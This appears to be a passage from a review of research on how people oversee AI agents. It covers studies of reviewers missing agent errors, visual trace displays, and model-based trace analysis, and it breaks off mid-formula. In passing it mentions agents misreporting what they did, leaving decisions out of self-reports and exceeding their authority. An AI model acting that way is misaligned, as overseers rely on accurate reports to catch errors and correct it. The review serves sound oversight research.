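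Much of the research on logs and alarms also assumes that something will draw attention to a problem, such as an error code or a rocket that explodes. People have difficulty judging how often problems occur without such a signal. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. Five agreed that the tools often missed real attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. An agent can also reach a wrong result through steps that all run successfully. In Suh and colleagues' example, the threshold that excluded partly correct answers would have produced no error message, and the later steps would have been consistent with it because they used the scores it produced.

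## What do people notice and miss when they review an agent's work?

When an agent reaches a wrong result without any error message, somebody has to notice the mistake by looking at the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that lets a person watch an agent work in a web browser, change its plan or take over. It shows the plan, each action with a short explanation, and a summary of each group of actions, beside screenshots of the browser.

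### Small errors with large effects

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people review an agent while doing other things. One task was about a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, who planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

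The most common cause was a missing price. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three arrived at the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Three people noticed that ticket prices also varied by day, but they disagreed about which price to use. One wanted the average, another the highest and the third the weekend price.

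The other tasks went better, but the errors were similar. One participant's agent ordered food from a pizza restaurant and recorded that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. Another task was to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. The section's heading was visible on the page, so a reviewer could have seen that the agent had skipped it.

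People did not always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough", which may have been sensible. The counts of wrong answers measure the joint result of the person and the agent, so they also include cases where somebody spotted an error but could not fix it.

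### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays, each linked to annotated screenshots, with the full trace still available beside them. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, reviewed finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was right or whether they had too little information to tell.

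| Display | What it contained | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A written justification, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist for the answer, and choices the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

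A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the user wants a train ticket for a Friday, the agent must have searched for Friday trains. An assumption fills in something the user did not specify, such as that the family would not bring guests to the museum.

People were good at accepting right answers whichever display they used, but much worse at rejecting wrong ones. The ranking of the displays is less certain, because participants made only 23 judgements of wrong answers with each display, and got 9, 12 and 15 of them right. Each display also had different tasks, and the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. People spent about a third longer with the display of requirements and assumptions, and consulted the full trace more often, so some of its advantage may have come from extra reading.

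When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible series of steps can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent carries out one of them badly. For example, a flowchart of the aquarium task might show the same box for looking up ticket prices whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

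How much a reasonable process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong answers also come from one. In terms of odds:

odds that the answer is right = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with a reasonable process ÷ share of wrong answers with a reasonable process)

As an illustration, suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 85% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise a reviewer's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to about 53%. If an agent's process nearly always looks reasonable, a reasonable process is very weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

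Participants also accepted answers because they came with evidence. One who accepted a wrong answer explained that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This reviewer had checked the display against their own list of criteria, so they would have missed any criterion absent from both. Others looked at only some of the screenshots when several supported the same point.

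Participants also used the process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One person noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this more easily than one the agent carried out badly. Participants also found it confusing to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. They liked the full trace less than any of the shorter displays, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first on average.

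### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Symbols marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with one close to the ordinary display. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could check the answers on the web and had a flexible limit of five minutes per task.

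The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = (average with the new display − average with the ordinary display) ÷ standard deviation

The effect sizes (g) include a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the new display (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48 (g = 0.18). When people missed an error, they were more confident in their mistaken judgement (g = 0.85).

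The published percentages and averages make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind participants judged correctly.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
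| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the ordinary one. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary display.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, the difference disappeared.

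These results are imprecise because each average for a missed error is based on only 11 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large. The intervals for speed and accuracy both include zero, but the accuracy interval also includes a substantial improvement, so the study can't rule out that the display helps people find errors.

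The checklist may have made people too confident. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. They suspect that a column of green ticks reassures people whether or not the ticks are correct. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Making more of the trace easy to check may therefore make reviewers more confident without helping them find the errors.

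Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern with a different tool. HANSEL picks out the web pages that an agent relied on for its answer and lets the user open them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Fourteen people used it for half of their tasks, and for the other half they had the agent's answer and links to its sources. The step-by-step trace was available throughout. When people reached the correct answer, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without.

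That confidence figure covers both right and wrong answers, so some of the increase may have been justified. But the researchers saw some participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions without examining whether those actions were correct. Others used the pages as a starting point for their own investigation.

Better displays can make people more accurate when the record is short. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked a language model's solutions to school maths problems. With plain text, people detected 73.5% of errors. With interactive displays that laid out the solution as highlighted steps, simple code or a diagram, they detected between 80.6% and 85.6% and were slightly faster.

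Each solution had only four to seven steps, and everything needed to find the mistake was on the page. By contrast, if the agent had never found the real price of a youth ticket, a reviewer could not have learned it from the aquarium trace. Participants in the maths study may also have expected mistakes, because 450 of the 500 solutions in the collection contained one. Someone reviewing a usually reliable agent has less reason to expect a mistake.

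### Defects that pass the tests

Software offers a clearer way to measure what reviewers miss, because researchers can plant a known defect in the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python programming tasks. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write a function, then could read, test or edit it before submitting it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

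They resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

The participants reviewed code and its output, and did not have to read long traces. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases, but failed to resolve it in four of the 30. They resolved two other defects by less targeted means.

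In one task, for example, the agent's code had to calculate what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. When people missed a problem, it was usually because they had not thought of a test that could reveal it. In five cases, though, they produced the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

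Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The accurate analysts in the Ariane study also spent more than twice as long as the others. This doesn't show that more time would have helped the programmers who missed the defect, because those who found it also needed time to fix it. When people succeeded, they spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that measured attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore classify careful reviewers as inactive.

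Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. People who often used agents did no better than others. Success also varied between tasks, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how many defects people would catch in other software.

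A larger experiment found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. In one example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it can reject a correct result when the same number appears twice.

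Programmers correctly judged 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Written explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations raised confidence from 3.99, with no explanation, to 4.25, and people were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones. An assertion is much shorter than a trace, so these errors had little to do with the amount of reading. These results are also a reason to be careful with agents' explanations of their own work, especially since self-reports leave out most of what agents do.

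### How developers review agents at work

Participants in an experiment know they are being tested, so they may check more carefully than they would at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never made a point of reading the recorded reasoning. They did most of their checking after the agent had finished, using several shortcuts.

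Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan. One read the plan and the final result and said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between." This works only if the agent follows its plan. Others relied on tests, which are quicker to review than code. One said that with good enough tests, developers would no longer need to look at the code. The programmers who missed silent defects had also trusted tests, though much weaker ones. One had run the checks and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

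Developers also made spot checks, such as scanning the names of new functions for any that seemed unnecessary. One developer compared the agent's actions with its recorded reasoning and took a match as a sign that it had done the right thing. But an agent that misunderstands a task may act consistently with its mistaken reasoning.

Developers relied most on the agent when they knew least about the subject. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed. Comparing results can catch mistakes that only one agent makes, but both may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

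Developers who took these shortcuts were not necessarily careless. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. Many planned the work with the agent and divided it into small tasks before the agent started, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest made it less important to watch each step. The same habits would be riskier for a run that lasts several hours and involves many decisions the developer did not foresee.

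In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) saw engineers' attention decline during a single task. They asked four software engineers, with experience ranging from less than a year to more than ten years, to use a coding agent called Cline to write a script that found and copied data from Excel files. Most of the engineers read the agent's plan closely. While it worked, two of them looked around the room, and another reacted to the results on the screen by saying "I'm not reading all of that." At the end, the engineers mainly checked whether the Excel file was right.

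Right afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. This is weak evidence that they reviewed the work badly, because an engineer can check a script without counting its functions. The engineer who refused to read everything also noticed inconsistencies in the output and got the agent to correct them. Checking only the output can be reasonable when a person knows what it should look like, as with copied columns in a spreadsheet. It is much less useful when the output is a single number, like the family's savings at the aquarium, and the reviewer can't judge it without knowing how the agent calculated it.

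In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated more severe agent failures as harder to notice. The study asked them about 23 ways, drawn from Reddit posts, in which agents depart from what their users expected, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not.

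These ratings measure what people believe about failures, and nobody tested whether those people could detect the failures. The effect of experience is also hard to interpret. Experiencing a failure may help people recognise it later, or the people who reported experiencing it may be those who found it obvious, since anyone who missed it would probably report never having experienced it.

### Checking one answer or learning how agents work

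In the experiments with agents, people judged whether individual pieces of work were right. The experiments did not measure how well people can use many runs to learn how agents usually work. Someone could miss the estimated ticket price and still learn a lot about how the agent searches a website, and catching the error might not show them whether the agent usually makes it.

Some evidence suggests that people learn where to look. In the first aquarium study, eight of the 12 participants expected to learn, with more time, what the agent could do and where to concentrate their checks. After three tasks, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. However, the feedback also alerted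 them to possible hidden defects, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

Any increase in vigilance may also fade quickly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference is more a reason for further research than a firm result. If the effect is real, analysts who read long series of successful runs may become less likely to notice the occasional bad one.

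Comparing runs of the same task might also reveal some of what an agent didn't do, which a single trace can't show. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study wanted this information, including which sources the agent had not consulted and which alternatives it had passed over. If another run had found the youth ticket price, for example, a reader comparing the two would have had good reason to question the estimate.

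Which details are useful also depends on the reader's purpose. While developing HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues went through 96 web-agent runs and marked the steps a person would need in order to check the final answer. They marked 297 of the 1,177 steps, or about 25%. The rest included page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A person checking an answer can probably ignore most of those steps, but an analyst studying how agents recover from failed attempts would need to read some of them.

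## Do visual displays of traces help?

Deleting steps from a trace in advance will suit only some readers. A visual display can instead rearrange the trace so that readers can find the steps they need, with the original text a click away. Woods and colleagues likewise wanted designers to organise data before selecting from it.

Researchers described at least ten visual displays of traces in 2026. In tests with known answers, such displays helped people find specific facts in a single trace faster and more accurately. There is much less evidence that they help people notice problems nobody has asked about, or learn from thousands of traces.

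### How a trace becomes a picture

The software first splits the trace into events. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a display for coding agents. VibeTrace records what each event did, what it produced, when it happened and what state it left the work in. It sorts actions into 12 types, such as reading a file, running a command or asking the user a question.

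The software then has to work out which events depended on which, because their order doesn't reveal this. Suppose an agent saves a file called prices.csv, searches the web for something unrelated, then runs a script that reads prices.csv. The script comes straight after the search but depends on the file. AgentTrails, a prototype that Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AGENTTRAILS*, finds such connections by matching names. It links an earlier output to a later tool call when:

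names found in the output ∩ names used in the call ≠ ∅

The two must share at least one identifier, such as a filename or web address. AgentTrails also collects weaker clues, such as a search term that appeared in an earlier result, and uses a language model to propose further links. It stores exact matches, weaker candidates and the model's additions separately, so a reader can check what supports each link. Even an exact match shows only that the script used the file, not that the file's contents influenced the agent's next decision.

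The resulting graph can make a calculation much easier to follow. In one trace, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. It computed an intermediate number from several independent values, then used that number in two later calculations. A reader of the graph can see at once that a mistake in that number would affect both later calculations. In the chronological trace, the related steps may be far apart.

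*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a similar display for scientific agents, uses a language model to choose all its links. The working agent reports each finished subtask to a second agent, called a monitor, which writes a short description of the subtask and chooses which earlier subtasks it depended on. Ordinary code then rejects links to subtasks that don't exist and links that would form a loop, but the monitor can still link a subtask to the wrong earlier one.

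Some displays also group events into phases. For *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) wrote rules that label each action of a coding agent as locating the problem, changing the code, checking the change, or general work. The label depends on context. Running a test counts as locating the problem before the agent edits anything, and as checking the change afterwards. The software then merges repeated actions. In one trace, an agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, ran it, changed the code and ran the script again. Graphectory Viewer drew one node for the script and coloured it for both phases.

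People can label these relationships themselves, but it takes a long time. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which two researchers labelled about 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results from 120 traces. The first round alone took them months. The TraceView tool makes labelling more convenient by showing both pieces of text beside a list of possible relationships, such as "repetition" or "misinterpretation".

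Finally, the software lays out the events and links each mark to the original step. The simplest layout is a timeline. *Agent ATO* (2026) draws every step as a rectangle in a row, with extra rows that highlight only the reading, writing or running of code, and a graph of token use underneath. More elaborate displays also use size and colour. In VibeTrace, nodes are larger if they took longer, their opacity shows how many tokens they used, and failed actions are red.

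Displays differ in what they show on drill-down, the designers' term for moving from a mark to the steps behind it. Clicking a node in Graphectory Viewer opens the agent's reasoning, command and result for every step the node represents. Clicking a node in Graph of Trace opens the monitor's description and the subtask's output, so a reader who doubts the description has to look for the original steps in a separate panel.

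The main displays suit different questions. Suh and colleagues built Atlas, the first in the table, for researchers who return to a long run they did not watch.

| Display | Form | A question it suits | How people tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Tree of directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected | Why did the run go this way? | 14 researchers rated it |
| AgentTrails | Graph linking tool calls to the data they used and produced | What does this result depend on? | No user study |
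| Graph of Trace | Graph of subtasks, drawn as the agent works | What has the agent done so far? | Five experts rated seven cases |
| Graphectory Viewer | Graph of actions coloured by phase, plus a flow chart covering many runs | Where did the agent go round in circles? | Five people searched sets of 25 traces |
| VibeTrace | Branching flow of actions that a user can correct | Which step should I change? | 20 people answered questions about 10 traces |

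VibeTrace also lets people act on what they find. One user asked an agent to build a web application that suggested meals, but disliked the visual style it chose. To avoid repeating a useful discussion about the application's features, the user created a new branch from the point just before the agent began building, and told the agent to agree on the design first. VibeTrace kept the abandoned branch on the screen in grey so the user could compare the two.

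### Recovering an agent's decisions

Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. The person with the shortest runs, which lasted 5 to 30 minutes, spent 30 to 60 minutes making sense of the results, longer than the agent had worked. Two people whose runs could exceed 19 hours reported spending "2+" hours. Most of the others spent one to two hours on runs that typically lasted one to eight hours. These are self-reported estimates, and "2+" has no upper limit, but they suggest that people examine a smaller share of the work as runs get longer.

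All 12 people had difficulty working out what the agent had decided and why. Some decisions concerned the direction of the research, such as dropping a promising hypothesis without explanation. Others were hard to find in the code. One person discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another noticed that a single faulty condition had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious.

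Several interviewees had built their own displays to cope. A neuroscientist made a grid by hand, with brain areas as rows, stages of a task as columns, and the verdict on a hypothesis in each cell. Others drew graphs of the dependencies between tasks. In Russell and colleagues' terms, they were searching for a representation. The variety of displays suggests that no single one would have suited everyone.

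Atlas puts the research goal at the root of a tree. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued and which it postponed or rejected, with a reason for each rejection. A separate canvas displays the run's papers, hypotheses, experiments and other outputs. Readers can arrange these as a list, timeline, set of clusters, table, scatter plot or graph, and can move from an output to the turn that produced it and back.

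For the comparison, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work. On average, an agent researched each question for 84 minutes and produced 170 outputs, most of them papers it had collected. The researchers spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and the same time reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. They could ask the agent questions in both workspaces.

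The median rating for how well people could tell what the agent had decided and why was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace, on a scale of 1 to 7. For making sense of the outputs, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it, and 13 of the 14 participants reported less work with Atlas.

The ordinary workspace held the same information. Its transcript included the paths the agent had postponed or rejected, but people often failed to find them among the other text. One participant said a path the agent had declined to pursue was "much more difficult to identify" there. In Atlas, eight participants used the rejected and postponed paths as a list of ideas for further research. This is good evidence that layout affects how easily people feel they can use a record, even when the content is the same.

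However, participants in the Atlas study rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. This matters because the checklist display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident in their mistaken judgements without helping them catch more errors. The strongest effect in the Atlas study was on confidence in what to do next, which increased for every participant. The tree may have helped them understand the runs better, or it may only have made the agent's work seem well reasoned, and the ratings would look the same either way.

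The runs reviewed in the ordinary workspace were also larger, with an average of 190 outputs compared with 151 in Atlas, mainly because the agent had found more papers. This difference varied so much between participants that it was probably due to chance, but it may have contributed to the heavier workload.

Another limitation is that Atlas builds the tree from notes that the agent was instructed to write about its decisions as it worked. At some stages, the instructions also asked for two or three options the agent was postponing, so some of the 22 postponed options listed in the average run may be there only because the agent was asked for them. A choice that the agent didn't record, such as limiting a sample to 20, could be missing from the tree. Readers would then have to find it in the code, as they would without Atlas.

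Six participants went on to use Atlas for about a week, and one of them found a clear mistake by using the tree. The agent's chat summary had led this person to believe that an experiment had run successfully. The tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset. This is only one case, but people tend to miss this kind of error when they rely on a self-report.

Several participants found the workspace with the display about as useful as the other one for judging whether findings contradicted each other or really answered the research question. One said they could read the final documents "with equal ease" in both.

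### Tests with known answers

Yan and colleagues did measure accuracy. They took excerpts from 10 real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions using VibeTrace's display and five using the ordinary log. They got 95% right with the display, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, taking an average of 99.7 seconds.

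These differences are large, and each person used both formats, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain them. But the task was much easier than reviewing a whole run. Even with the ordinary log, people answered in under two minutes, while TRAIL's annotators took at least half an hour per trace on average. People who are asked what caused an error also know that there is one, whereas participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong.

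*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with longer traces. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two traces, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard with the same categories of information. They answered 93% correctly in an average of 90 seconds with AgentGUI, and 80% in 145 seconds with the dashboard. One score of 50% with the dashboard explains part of the gap in accuracy. People saved the most time on questions about how long the agent had spent on each activity and what files it had produced. Participants received guidance on where to look, so the test measured how quickly they could find information more than whether they would have known to look for it.

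*DiLLS* (2026) describes a display that organises the work of several agents into plans, actions and individual operations. Twelve people each had 20 minutes to diagnose a failed run with the display and another with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the display and 2.25 with the log, and their confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with the display and 3.42 with the log. The researchers asked participants to give evidence for each failure but had no definitive list to check them against, so it is unclear whether the reported failures were real.

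People who used DiLLS also agreed with each other more. Three people examined each case in each format. Of the failures reported with the display, 58% were identified by all three, compared with 20% of those reported with the log. The display may have helped them find the real problems, or they may have followed the same cues, because DiLLS marks actions as completed or failed and asks the agents to assess their own progress. One participant caught a wrong assessment, in which the agents had recorded progress after finding a web address they had already found under an earlier plan.

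The evidence for Graph of Trace is weaker. Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used it in seven cases where an agent reproduced or explored research from their fields. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links correct. They rated its usability 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for working from conversations, logs and code. Nobody tested whether they understood the research better.

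The lower rating is also hard to interpret. One of the seven scores behind it is 0.8, although the scale started at 1. Each of the seven is exactly 40%, 60% or 80% of the score the same case received with the graph, so the experts may not have rated the raw material separately. The researchers may instead have asked them how much worse it was than the graph and calculated the scores from their answers.

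### From one run to thousands

A picture of one run can be very compact. Jyu and colleagues converted 3,973 coding-agent traces, averaging 35,664 lines each, into graphs averaging about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions shrank the graphs by only about 15%. Most of the reduction came from hiding the text of each step until someone clicks on it. An analyst who needs that text therefore still has almost as much to read, although the graph may make it easier to choose where to start.

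Even at 35 nodes each, the whole collection would contain about 137,000 nodes. Nobody could study that many graphs, so Graphectory Viewer also has a flow chart that combines runs. It reduces each run to its sequence of phases and treats consecutive steps in the same phase as one:

locate, locate, locate, change, check, check → locate, change, check

The width of each band in the chart shows how many runs moved from one phase to the next. An analyst can compare successful and failed runs to see, for example, whether the failed ones more often returned to locating the problem after a check. But the chart doesn't distinguish an agent that checked its work once from one that checked it ten times in a row. A control removes uncommon paths, which makes the chart easier to read but may hide the paths a safety investigator is looking for.

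Jyu and colleagues, who designed the flow chart, report noticing useful patterns across the collection. Agents often got stuck repeating the same searches or tests on difficult tasks, and long passages of reasoning sometimes came before trivial actions. The designers did not test whether other analysts would draw correct conclusions from the flow chart, or whether reading a random sample of traces would have revealed as much.

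Jyu and colleagues used smaller sets of traces in their user test. Five people had ten minutes to find traces with certain features, first in a set of 25 with a command-line viewer and then in another set with Graphectory Viewer. They got 2 of 25 answers right with the first tool and 21 of 25 with the second, but they had already practised the tasks by the time they used the second. The features included a command repeated at least 20 times and a tool result longer than 20,000 characters, which a short program could find without any display. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and that the tasks may have favoured visual search.

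Visual displays are more promising for comparing a few runs of the same task, because the analyst can line the runs up by what each was trying to achieve. *InconLens* (2026) describes a display that divides a task into milestones, such as finding the price of a share, and draws the runs as bands flowing from one milestone to the next. Green bands represent success, red bands represent failure, and orange bands represent runs that failed at first and then recovered. An analyst interested in normal work would particularly want to find the runs that recovered.

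An expert used InconLens to examine five failed attempts by AI agents to rebalance an investment portfolio. In some, the agents searched the same websites repeatedly until a CAPTCHA blocked them, which no error message reported. In others, the agents switched to writing a script to fetch the prices and got further. The expert noticed this difference by comparing the runs, then confirmed the cause in the original traces. She had helped with the design study, so she was not a typical user, but the case shows how comparing runs can reveal an option that a failed run never tried.

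AgentTrails also combines runs by merging tool calls with similar inputs, outputs and positions in the workflow. In a comparison of three analyses of genetic data, the best-scoring run followed a direct path, and the others made additional calls away from it. Those calls may have been wasteful, or sensible checks that did not raise the score. Wu and colleagues have not yet assessed how well the method works on very long traces or large collections.

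Both methods depend on the runs having something in common. If agents approach an open-ended task in completely different ways, broad milestones will hide important differences and narrow ones will apply to only a few runs. InconLens lets people edit the milestones a language model suggests. This is practical for five runs of one task but would be laborious for thousands of different tasks.

### What displays cost

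People have to learn a display before it saves them time. Participants in the Atlas study had a 20-minute demonstration and tutorial for each workspace, yet three of the 14 preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping track of where they were. Two of those three said they were still learning. In the week-long trial of Atlas, most people stayed in the chat panel and did not discover the other ways of arranging the outputs on their own. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that their new display was hard to learn.

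The eight experienced users who tried VibeTrace on two coding tasks were similarly selective. They typically started with the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant part of the run, and then looked at the details. Six spent most of their time in the trace display and two in the conversation. A team that reads traces only occasionally may therefore get more from a familiar log with good links than from a new visual display.

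Adding detail to a display can also make it harder to read. An early version of InconLens showed each run at each milestone as a small circular symbol that combined correctness, the size of any error, the number of rounds and the contribution of each agent. Experts found this overwhelming, so a later version used the simpler flow chart and moved the details to another view.

Readers may not understand why the software grouped things the way it did. One Atlas user, a visualisation researcher, preferred the table because the basis for the clusters was unclear. Clusters made by a language model are especially hard to check without reading their contents. Even explicit labels can be confusing. Sajadi and colleagues asked five researchers whether they could interpret TraceView's graph without guessing, and the answers ranged from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale.

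Wrong links are a more serious problem, because a reader may have no reason to question them. In the evaluation of Graph of Trace, 96% of links were correct. If errors were independent, the chance that a chain of 10 links contained no mistake would be:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

Real errors probably cluster in the more complicated parts of a run, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that an analyst who follows a finding back through many steps should check the links against the original trace. AgentTrails makes this easier by recording the evidence for each link. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true dependencies in 10 traces by hand to measure how many the software finds, but have reported only that early results were promising.

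A red mark can also mislead, because a harmless failure can look the same as a serious one. One VibeTrace user saw three failed actions, all marked red, in a branch of a long run. The first hit a temporary limit on web searches, but later searches worked normally. The other two failed because the agent lacked permission to write files, which stopped it from producing the web page the user wanted. To tell these failures apart, the user had to read the details and the agent's closing explanation.

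Parallel agents make this harder. When an agent in Graph of Trace began a new line of work late in a long run, the monitor sometimes attached it to the end of the previous one, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the first had influenced the second. Gao and colleagues also expect their display to become hard to use with hundreds of nodes, because it cannot yet fold a group of subtasks into one. Most of the graphs in their evaluation had fewer than 22 nodes.

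In Atlas, each node is a turn by a single agent. Suh and colleagues doubt that this will work for large teams of agents, because a decision may emerge from an exchange between several agents without any of them making it at a particular step. AgentGUI can display many agents at once, each at its own desk in a cartoon office, but each question in its user test was about a single trace.

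## Can language models read the traces instead?

People still have to read the traces in a visual display, but a language model can read every trace in a collection and produce something much shorter, such as an answer to a set question, a label or a list of groups. Analysts have used models this way to find broken tests, cheating and refusals that weren't apparent from the scores. Models are less reliable at finding the step where a run went wrong, and it is hard to measure how often they miss something rare.

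### From traces to groups

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude, without employees having to read their conversations. Clio works on conversations, but tools for agent traces follow much the same procedure. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software adds details that it can count, such as the number of turns.
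2. Another model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Software sorts the vectors into groups.
4. A language model looks at samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The tool combines these groups into broader ones, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

For the third stage, Clio uses a standard method called k-means. It looks for a chosen number of group centres, *k*, that make this total as small as possible:

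total = sum, over all answers, of (distance from the answer's vector to the nearest centre)²

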